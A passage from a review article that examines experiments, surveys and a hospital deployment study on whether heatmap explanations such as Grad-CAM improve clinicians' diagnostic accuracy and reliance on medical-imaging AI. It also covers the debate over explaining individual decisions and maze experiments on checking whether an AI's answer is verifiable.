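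A larger experiment on skin cancer did include wrong predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified images. The clinicians first worked without AI. Each then judged about 15 images with the AI's prediction, and later judged the same images again with an explanation added.

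The classifier looks for established signs of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the signs and outlines the regions where it detected them. The outlines enclose only the hotter parts of Grad-CAM maps. Chanda and colleagues chose this combination because they think a heatmap alone encourages confirmation bias. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the classifier used that feature, although it may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

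Accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages for melanomas and for harmless moles.

| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all predictions | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's prediction improved the clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the explanation improved it by less than one more, which was not significant (p = 0.34). However, the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by almost 18%. Chanda and colleagues present this as progress towards using such systems in clinics. That seems doubtful, since the explanation increased confidence without measurably improving accuracy.

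The clinicians also agreed with the AI significantly more often after seeing explanations. The rise in their agreement with wrong predictions was not significant by itself, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. If the classifier made errors as often as on its test images, each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions. The experiment therefore does not establish that the explanations increased overreliance, but a substantial increase remains possible.

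The study also can't separate the effect of the outlines from that of the words, because the explanation phase introduced both at once, along with information on how confident the classifier was. That phase also always came last. The gains in trust may therefore have little to do with the marked regions.

### Deliberately biased models

A heatmap could still be valuable if it protected clinicians from a model that relies on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary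 disease.

Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps for a biased model often marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have given clinicians reason to doubt its predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points.

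| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions worsened clinicians' performance far more than the standard ones improved it, and heatmaps reduced the harm by only about a fifth. This reduction of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps may have given some protection, but even at the most favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have done several points worse than if they had never seen the biased model.

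The design is stronger than that of most experiments in this field because it tests both sound and faulty models, each with and without heatmaps. Participants with medical training did not reliably treat a strange heatmap as a warning. This agrees with the results of Chu and colleagues, whose lay participants kept using a model's age estimates when its heatmaps marked the wall behind the face.

### Heatmaps compared with explanations in words

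*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. The AI always suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. It gave no explanation in the first condition, a Grad-CAM map in the second, a short written explanation in the style of a radiology report in the third, and both the map and the written explanation in the fourth.

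The AI's suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Participants answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The best fifth earned double pay. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. This let the researchers see how an explanation affects people's opinion of the same model.

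Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with the written explanation than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both together. Written explanations seem to have made participants more likely to agree with the AI in general. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time with the written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

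Kayser and colleagues conclude that text causes overreliance and that adding a heatmap alleviates it. The comparison supports this, but the claim is modest because the heatmap offset a problem that the text had created. Kayser and colleagues do not report that people rejected significantly more wrong suggestions with a heatmap than with no explanation.

Three experienced radiologists then rated the quality of each explanation from 1 to 7, based on how much of its information was medically correct. The rating does not measure faithfulness, because a map can mark a real abnormality that the classifier ignored. It also does not depend on whether the AI's suggestion was right, so a high- or low-quality explanation can accompany a right or wrong suggestion, which gives four cases.

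| | The AI is wrong | The AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Revealing: the user may notice the error | Confusing: the user may reject a right suggestion |
| Good explanation | Misleading: the user may accept the error | Convincing: the user accepts a right suggestion |

In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its well-rated explanations led participants to agree. In a revealing case, it wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

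When the quality of the heatmap didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with the suggestion alone. When the two matched, a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the suggestion alone, and by 4.5 points over the heatmap alone. Text alone brought no such gain. So clinicians do use the information in a heatmap, but in this experiment the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

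It is hard to predict how often they would cancel out in a hospital, because Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally represented. They also note that explanations of wrong suggestions generally contained much less correct information, so a poor map is some warning that the suggestion may be wrong. But a clinician working alone has no panel of radiologists to rate the map, and has to judge it with the same knowledge she uses to judge the X-ray.

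The participants' preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing which explanation to install. On average, they ranked the model with written explanations first and the model with heatmaps last, slightly behind the model with no explanations. They also thought the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model. Heatmaps also raised the average time per X-ray from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

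### Marked regions compared with similar images

Lay people did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM maps in the experiments on ImageNet photographs and mushrooms. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues got a different result with physicians in *Care to Explain?* (Radiology, 2024). They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some physicians saw the relevant region marked on the X-ray, and others saw a comparison with example images of the suggested diagnosis.

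When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with marked regions and 85.3% accurate with examples. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with marked regions and 26.1% with examples. Marked regions also led them to accept or reject the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

If w is the share of wrong advice, marked regions change accuracy relative to examples by

7.5 × (1 − w) − 2.5 × w

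percentage points. This remains positive until three quarters of the advice is wrong, so marked regions would give higher accuracy with any AI that a hospital might reasonably use. But they did not make physicians better at catching errors. Only about a quarter of the judgements were right when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation came with it.

The experiment compared two kinds of explanation with each other but not with the advice alone, so it can't show that either one helped. It also didn't measure how many of these X-rays the physicians would have misread without AI. The results most likely differ from those with lay people because a physician can inspect a marked region and recognise an abnormality there, while someone who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like gains more from seeing one.

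Radiologists can also find examples persuasive when they shouldn't. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using a prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's features, or the prediction with both scores and example images. The explanations improved the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was right, but tended to reduce it when the prediction was wrong. With six participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used examples to explain estimates of how far a pregnancy had advanced. Clinicians became more confident, but their trust and reliance did not change significantly, and some did worse with the explanations.

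### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In most experiments, clinicians already know the AI's prediction when they see the heatmap. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed the heatmap first in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Their participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, looked at X-rays of arms and hands and said whether each showed an abnormality. They then saw a Grad-CAM map of the same image and answered again. After that, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage.

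The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. Each participant received three of the 21 at random. The table gives average accuracy at each stage.

| | Before any AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Both groups, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
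| Both groups, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Even on examinations that the AI got right, the heatmap did not improve participants' accuracy, whereas the diagnosis improved it substantially. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap (p = 0.015) and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

This is probably partly because a heatmap is hard to interpret without the model's prediction. The model has only two possible answers, and it produces a map for either. A radiographer who sees heat on a wrist bone but doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the bone counted as evidence for or against a fracture. If the heat lies away from a fracture she has noticed, she may begin to doubt what she saw.

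Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers. The students said that the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers. On examinations that the AI got wrong, the heatmap and diagnosis together lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Both groups' trust in AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 during the experiment, which seems sensible given that the model was wrong almost half the time.

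The conditions were poor for reading X-rays. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and only 3% used the kind of screen hospitals use for X-rays. Twelve of the 21 examinations showed no abnormality, so someone who answered "normal" every time would have been right on 57% of them, about as often as the qualified radiographers were before they saw any AI output. The result is therefore better evidence that heatmaps can confuse people than of how much they would confuse a radiographer at work.

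The last two rows of the table also cover different X-rays, and before they saw any AI output, participants did better on the examinations that the AI later got wrong. Changes along a row are therefore more informative than differences between rows. Any experiment that always pairs an image with the same advice has a similar problem. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, which gave people 18 correct and 6 wrong recommendations about chest X-rays, acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from features of the images.

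An experiment with more experienced people shows how a heatmap can lower their opinion of an accurate model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 radiographers with additional training in writing diagnoses. Each read 18 examinations of arms and hands, again seeing the Grad-CAM map before the AI's diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis matched the radiographers' majority view on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study. But on abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time, meaning it marked none of the areas where they had found a problem.

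The radiographers' trust correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heatmap (0.52 and 0.58 on two measures of correlation) than with their agreement with the diagnosis (0.31 and 0.37). A misplaced heatmap can therefore lower trust in a correct diagnosis. That distrust is appropriate if the model relied on something irrelevant, but not if Grad-CAM misrepresented a sound model.

Trust made little difference to what they did, since only two of the 12 indicated that they would change their diagnosis in response to the AI. The experiment can't show whether they were right to keep their diagnoses, because the participants' own majority view was used as the correct answer. This made it impossible to identify cases where the AI was right and most of them were wrong.

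### When more explanation makes things worse

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis that suggests caution about adding detail to an uninformative heatmap. Twenty-eight clinicians received increasing levels of explanation, including saliency maps. As the explanations became more detailed, clinicians found them harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses, but their trust did not change significantly. The simplest version of the system worked better than the more elaborate ones.

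Here too, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy when the model's prediction was correct and reduced it when the prediction was wrong. Because the levels of explanation added several things to the display, the experiment is better evidence about the amount of explanation than about heatmaps in particular. But it shows that clinicians' accuracy can fall while their reported trust in a system stays the same.

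An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had a similar result. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. DHInsights, describing what seems to be the same experiment, reports that explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy beyond the prediction alone, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This is useful because doctors who know when they are unsure can ask for a second opinion. In the melanoma result, by contrast, confidence rose while accuracy hardly changed.

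### Annotated brain scans

The most favourable result for marked regions comes from an experiment on bleeding inside the skull. The research team, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), described it in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Yesil (2026) reported on it in October 2026, in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, after it appeared in The Lancet Digital Health.

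The analysis covered 125 participants from ten countries, of whom 50 were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees. Each reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans three times, in separate sessions and random order. They had no AI in one session, saw the AI's prediction in another, and saw the prediction with annotations on the scan in a third. The AI was right for 80% of the patients.

Every participant saw every scan in all three conditions, so differences in participants' skill or the scans' difficulty can't explain the results. The random order also guards against the practice effects that complicate the neurosurgeon and melanoma experiments. Gaube and colleagues found that annotated predictions reduced underreliance and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Participants, especially those who were not radiologists, also rated annotated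 predictions as more useful than plain ones.

The size of the annotations' own effect is less clear. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct annotated predictions compared with no AI. For someone who is right on 80% of scans without help, this would raise accuracy to about 88% (odds of 4 to 1 become 7.4 to 1). But the increase includes whatever the prediction would have achieved without annotations, and it applies only to cases in which the AI was right.

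Annotations of this kind are not necessarily comparable to Grad-CAM maps. An annotation that points to a suspected bleed gives the doctor something to check, whereas the heat in a coarse Grad-CAM map may spread well beyond the bleed or miss it. The result shows that telling clinicians where to look can help, but it would apply to Grad-CAM only where its maps are precise enough to guide them.

Gaube and colleagues also found that participants often rejected correct predictions when they were uncertain, and that this underreliance lowered their performance more than accepting wrong predictions did. *Calibrating Reliance* reports the same imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart recordings. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by two points, and ignoring good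 advice was more common than following bad advice and did more harm.

The share of wrong advice may account for some of this. Suppose a clinician overrides 15% of right predictions and accepts 40% of wrong ones. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, as in the brain-scan experiment, she makes six errors through underreliance and four through overreliance. With 25 of each, the same habits would lead to about four errors through underreliance and ten through overreliance.

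### Expertise, kind of explanation and share of wrong advice

These experiments gave conflicting results about who benefits from explanations. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and other colleagues, physicians received correct advice about X-rays, with or without annotations. The annotations clearly helped non-radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports the researchers' view that doctors in internal and emergency medicine may benefit most from such software. In the melanoma experiment, by contrast, clinicians with more experience examining magnified moles tended to gain more from explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the prediction alone and lost the most when explanations were added.

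Both results make sense if less experienced clinicians are easier to persuade. That would have helped them in the X-ray experiment, where all the advice was correct, but not in the experiment with student radiographers, where the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. Experienced clinicians can check a marked region against their own knowledge, but they have less to gain because they would have noticed many of the abnormalities anyway. This explanation is untested, because none of these experiments varied expertise and the share of wrong advice independently.

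The kind of explanation seems to matter at least as much. The clearest gains, in the brain-scan and X-ray experiments, came from annotations that mark a finding. SmoothGrad heatmaps added no measurable benefit for neurosurgeons, and Grad-CAM maps alone brought no significant overall gain on chest X-rays. Showing the map before the diagnosis lowered accuracy on abnormal examinations. Other differences between the experiments could have contributed, but annotations have the obvious advantage that a doctor can verify them, for example by checking whether there is blood at the marked spot.

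Even a precise mark on an image lets a clinician verify only part of the prediction. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with people who used explanations of an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and notice errors there, but not evaluate how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. The same difficulty arises with a chest X-ray when the model finds the right shadow but misidentifies it.

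The measured effect of an explanation depends on how much of the AI's advice is wrong. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes clinicians more likely to accept it raises their accuracy, so an experiment can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one. When 20% or 30% of the advice is wrong, as in the experiments on brain scans and chest X-rays, the losses from accepting wrong predictions count against the gains from accepting right ones. The experiment with biased models comes closest to testing whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a fault, and clinicians who saw them were still about nine points less accurate than they had been without any AI.

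## Surveys, a systematic review and use in hospitals

Clinicians often say that they trust and understand an AI better when its output comes with an explanation, even where explanations have little effect on their diagnoses in experiments. Ud Din and colleagues found this discrepancy in a systematic review of studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. They searched five databases up to November 2025, found 9,305 records and kept 51 studies. They read another 90 papers in full but excluded them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

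Of the 51 studies, 37 used explanations that assign importance to parts of the input, as heatmaps do. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. Eleven studies used examples, such as similar cases, and six used medical concepts.

### What the review counted

The table shows how many studies reported each kind of result. It includes only studies that measured the outcome directly, for example with a questionnaire or a diagnostic task.

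| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. It is the outcome closest to overreliance and the one researchers measured least often. The six studies had fewer than 90 participants in total.

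The tallies cover all kinds of explanation, so the 24 positive results for trust do not all concern heatmaps. This matters most for safety, where both positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians think harder, which the review classes as example-based. The study that found no effect on safety gave 16 orthopaedists coloured saliency maps in addition to the AI's predictions.

One of the two negative safety results is hard to interpret because Ud Din and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one passage, they say that ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong, which would be alarming. In another, 86% is the rate at which the clinicians agreed with the AI's predictions across all explanation formats, which might be reasonable if most of the predictions were right.

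The 23 positive results for decisions don't isolate the effect of explanations either, because the review includes comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with an unexplained prediction. It lists the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons as a positive result, although the heatmap added no significant gain in that experiment.

### Small samples and some miscounts

The median study had ten clinicians. If seven out of ten say that a heatmap increased their trust, the true share among clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A tally of studies gives a study of ten clinicians the same weight as one with 100 participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

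Many studies also had nothing to compare the explanation with. In 20 of them, clinicians only rated what they saw. Such ratings can show that clinicians trust a system, but not that the explanation increased their trust. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of such research, found that few studies tested their results for statistical significance and that this led to overly optimistic conclusions.

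Some of the review's subtotals don't match its total. The counts by study design add up to 52 (20 + 15 + 14 + 3), and so do the risk-of-bias ratings (31 + 13 + 8). Perhaps one study was entered twice, which would hardly change the overall findings.

A more serious problem is that the 118 participants in the largest study had no medical expertise, yet they make up 14% of the 861 "clinicians" in the review. The study compared heatmaps with counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to look for the AI to change its prediction. Participants trusted the counterfactual images more and found them more satisfying. Ud Din and colleagues call this the strongest evidence for example-based explanations, but it doesn't show that doctors would make better diagnoses with them.

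The review's warning that liking an explanation doesn't mean benefiting from it is better supported. Ud Din and colleagues report that none of the eight studies with a low risk of bias showed that a heatmap improved diagnoses beyond what the prediction alone achieved. They also mention an experiment they excluded because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce their overreliance on wrong suggestions.

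None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better, or whether clinicians learned over time when to rely on the AI. A doctor who has seen a thousand heatmaps might have stopped looking at them, or might interpret them better than a study participant who has seen 20.

### A heatmap in the emergency department

Radiology accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, according to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the devices display heatmaps or how often doctors look at the heatmaps. Studies of heatmaps in working hospitals are rare.

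Ud Din and colleagues give particular weight to one such study, but the original paper doesn't support their description of it. They report that 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, used a different kind of map and did not measure whether diagnoses changed. Ud Din and colleagues also leave the study out of their own list of those that used Grad-CAM.

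The hospitals belonged to UC San Diego Health, which introduced the tool in March 2020, 12 days after the US government declared a COVID-19 emergency. The tool coloured each pixel of a chest X-ray according to the probability that the lung showed signs of pneumonia at that point. Because the colours were the prediction itself, they could not misrepresent the model in the way a Grad-CAM map can.

For a month, research assistants contacted physicians while they were dealing with an X-ray and asked them three questions about it. The 45 physicians answered the questions for 202 X-rays.

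| Answer | Number of X-rays |
|---|---|
| The map was easy to use | 178 of 202 |
| The map contributed to a medical decision | 41 of 202 |
| It contributed to the treatment plan | 12 of those 41 |
| It contributed to decisions about further tests | 11 of those 41 |
| It contributed to the final diagnosis | 6 of those 41 |

In the survey by Carlile and colleagues, physicians said that the map had contributed to the final diagnosis for 3% of the X-rays. The map may only have confirmed what they already thought, and people don't always notice what influenced them. The survey also had no comparison group, and physicians could decline to answer. Carlile and colleagues describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, which they planned to test in a randomized trial.

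Several things may explain why the map did not contribute more often. Emergency physicians can also use the patient's symptoms and laboratory tests, and their own reading of the X-ray probably matched the AI's in many cases. The map took four minutes on average to appear, by which time a busy physician might have moved on. It also carried the label "for investigational use only".

False alarms may also have mattered. In earlier tests, the algorithm detected 82.8% of pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 72.6% of the other X-rays. If ten of 100 patients had pneumonia, it would flag about eight of them and about 25 of the 90 without it. Three out of four alarms would be false, and a physician who learned this would be right to give the map little weight.

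The tool helped some patients. Several physicians told Carlile and colleagues that it had pointed out faint signs of pneumonia they had missed. Others had ordered COVID-19 tests because of it, some of which came back positive. UC San Diego Health (2020) described a patient with no symptoms of COVID-19 who had an X-ray for other reasons. The AI indicated early pneumonia, and a radiologist later confirmed it. But nobody counted how often the map led to unnecessary tests, so these cases can't show whether it did more good than harm.

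Another hospital study in the review did use Grad-CAM. It tested a system that grades narrowing of the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, from ultrasound videos, and reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres. Ud Din and colleagues don't report how clinicians did with the system's prediction alone, so it's unclear whether the heatmap contributed to the improvement.

### What clinicians say they want

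In the review's largest survey of clinicians, 97 people from several specialties rated explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses highly for understanding and trust. Ud Din and colleagues write that the explanations were Grad-CAM maps, but their table of methods lists the study under LIME and SHAP, so the survey is poor evidence about Grad-CAM in particular.

In *Evaluating explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues asked medical professionals to compare Grad-CAM with LIME. The professionals found Grad-CAM more coherent and trusted it more, but had doubts about its usability in a clinic. Ten radiologists who looked at heatmaps for prostate MRI scans were much more critical. They reported low trust and saw no clinical use for the heatmaps, mainly because they marked the wrong places.

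High ratings for understanding can be misleading. In *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025), 27 clinicians judged AI analyses of retinal scans, which doctors use to look for eye damage from cancer drugs. Ud Din and colleagues report that these clinicians often overestimated their understanding of the AI's outputs. Ud Din and colleagues also describe all 27 as ophthalmologists, but the group consisted of ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists.

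More encouragingly, Wysocki and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations led experienced clinicians to trust it less. Less experienced clinicians reacted in mixed ways. Each group was small, so the results only weakly suggest that expertise helps. The researchers also measured trust by questionnaire rather than by whether the clinicians overrode the AI.

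Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez gave a questionnaire to 41 health professionals and interviewed six. Participants ranked clinical validation and the absence of bias above explainability as reasons to trust an AI. They still consistently asked for explanations in every clinical context, not only when they disagreed with the system, and saw them as an aid to their own reasoning. These answers are compatible, since a doctor can want to know why a system made a suggestion without taking the reason as proof that the system works.

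Dutch clinicians gave similar answers in interviews that Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed. The eight clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an AI's output and what to do next, while the eight AI experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. Participants largely left it to institutions to make sure a system deserved trust. Heatmaps don't meet the clinicians' needs well, because they describe the model without telling the doctor what to do.

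Clinicians can also find one AI system less explainable than another without trusting it less. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each read about one of three AI systems. They rated a triage system as less explainable (3.92 on average) than the other two (4.47 and 4.54), but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The study was too small to detect small or moderate differences, and the systems differed in other ways that could have affected trust.

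These surveys record opinions about whole systems, whereas a doctor has to decide about single patients. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the research, suggests that explanations may work differently at these two levels. They often increased clinicians' trust in highly accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell a system's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, and explanations occasionally made them more likely to accept the incorrect ones.

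### The case against explaining single decisions

Ghassemi and colleagues based an influential objection on this difference in 2021. They argued that explanations of single decisions give doctors false reassurance, and that thorough validation (testing how well a system performs on real patients) should come first. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this objection in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. In their summary of it, explanations can help to describe how a model behaves in general, but a doctor with one patient often can't judge whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on unjustified intuition.

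A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight a kidney may assume that the model recognised the kidney. Similarly, a dermatologist who sees a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole may assume that the model recognised that feature. In each case the doctor has supplied the medical reason herself, and she may become more confident in the prediction.

Experiments with clinicians mostly support this objection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, but have not necessarily made them better at telling right advice from wrong. In the melanoma experiment, explanations made clinicians more confident but not measurably more accurate, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues feared.

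Cinà and colleagues make a good case for explainable AI in general, but not for heatmaps. They concede much of the objection for images, since a single pixel has no meaning of its own and nobody can see which pattern the model recognised in a highlighted area. They argue that the objection is weaker for health records. If an explanation shows that a prediction depended on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor knows what these are and can consider whether they make sense as reasons.

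### Why validation may not be enough

Some critics go further than Ghassemi and colleagues and regard explanations as secondary once trials have shown that a system works. They argue that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, so they could use an opaque AI in the same way. Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can demand both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. They also think that radiography machines are a better comparison than drugs. Only trained specialists may operate these machines, because someone has to understand how they can fail.

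Their practical argument is that explanations can improve validation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those a hospital treats. If developers see that a model relies on something medically implausible, they can discard the model before a trial. Accuracy figures might not reveal this fault if the test images contain the same spurious cue as the training images. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this use of heatmaps, since it concerns the model's general behaviour and not one patient's diagnosis.

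If validation shows that a classifier is right for 90 of 100 patients, the doctor knows that about ten predictions are wrong but not which ones. Explanations are supposed to solve this problem, but there is little evidence that heatmaps do.

Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors who see explanations every day could notice faults that emerge after a hospital installs a system. The experiment with deliberately biased models gives some reason for doubt, because heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from those models. But monitoring is easier than protecting each patient, which requires every doctor to notice the fault every time. A hospital can withdraw a faulty system after a few doctors report it. None of the experiments with clinicians tested whether heatmaps lead doctors to report faults.

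Cinà and colleagues answer the objection that people misread explanations by pointing out that researchers also misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. They recommend training users rather than abandoning explanations. Training might prevent some mistakes, such as taking the hottest spot for the site of a disease, but it can't supply information that the heatmap lacks.

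The remaining argument for giving reasons is that doctors owe them to their patients. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of a system that flags high-risk patients in HIV care, argues that clinicians must be able to justify an AI's decisions to themselves and to patients. Its participants wanted to know why the system had flagged someone before they decided whether to act. This is a strong reason to want explanations, but the explanations must be accurate. A doctor who shows a patient a heatmap that misrepresents the model has not justified the decision, even if both find the heatmap convincing.

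## When explanations help people catch errors, and designs tested for it

Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors if they make its answers easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

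### The cost of checking

The highlighted path made no measurable difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 cells. On 50 × 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance, and participants also found the right exit more often. Solving a small maze takes little longer than checking a path through it, but solving a large one takes much longer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore treat overreliance as a choice. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. In one experiment, participants also overrelied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If checking always led to the right exit, it would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 100%, adding 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent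 at the lower one. By the same reasoning, people have less to gain from checking an AI that is rarely wrong.

When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, making the errors obvious, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They classified 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this, and by whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. People working with the AI did better in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, predictions with confidence scores had also worked without explanations. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were known.

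Fok and Weld also point out that accepting an answer unchecked can be sensible. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is the better policy, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge people by whether they rely on whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. This is fairer to users who cannot check, but it does not measure whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

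### What a heatmap lets people check

A path drawn through a maze contains everything a person needs to check the answer. A heatmap shows only a location in the image, so its value depends on whether that location is enough to tell whether the classifier is right.

A heatmap can help when a classifier relies on a hospital's mark. If the map for "pneumonia" highlights the mark in the corner of an X-ray, a doctor can see at a glance that the model relied on irrelevant evidence. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which the heatmap for a lung cancer prediction highlights an artifact outside the lung. The doctor then has grounds to disregard the prediction and has to read the X-ray as if she had no AI. But the patient may still have the disease, so if she treats the irrelevant evidence as proof that the prediction is wrong, she may reject a correct one.

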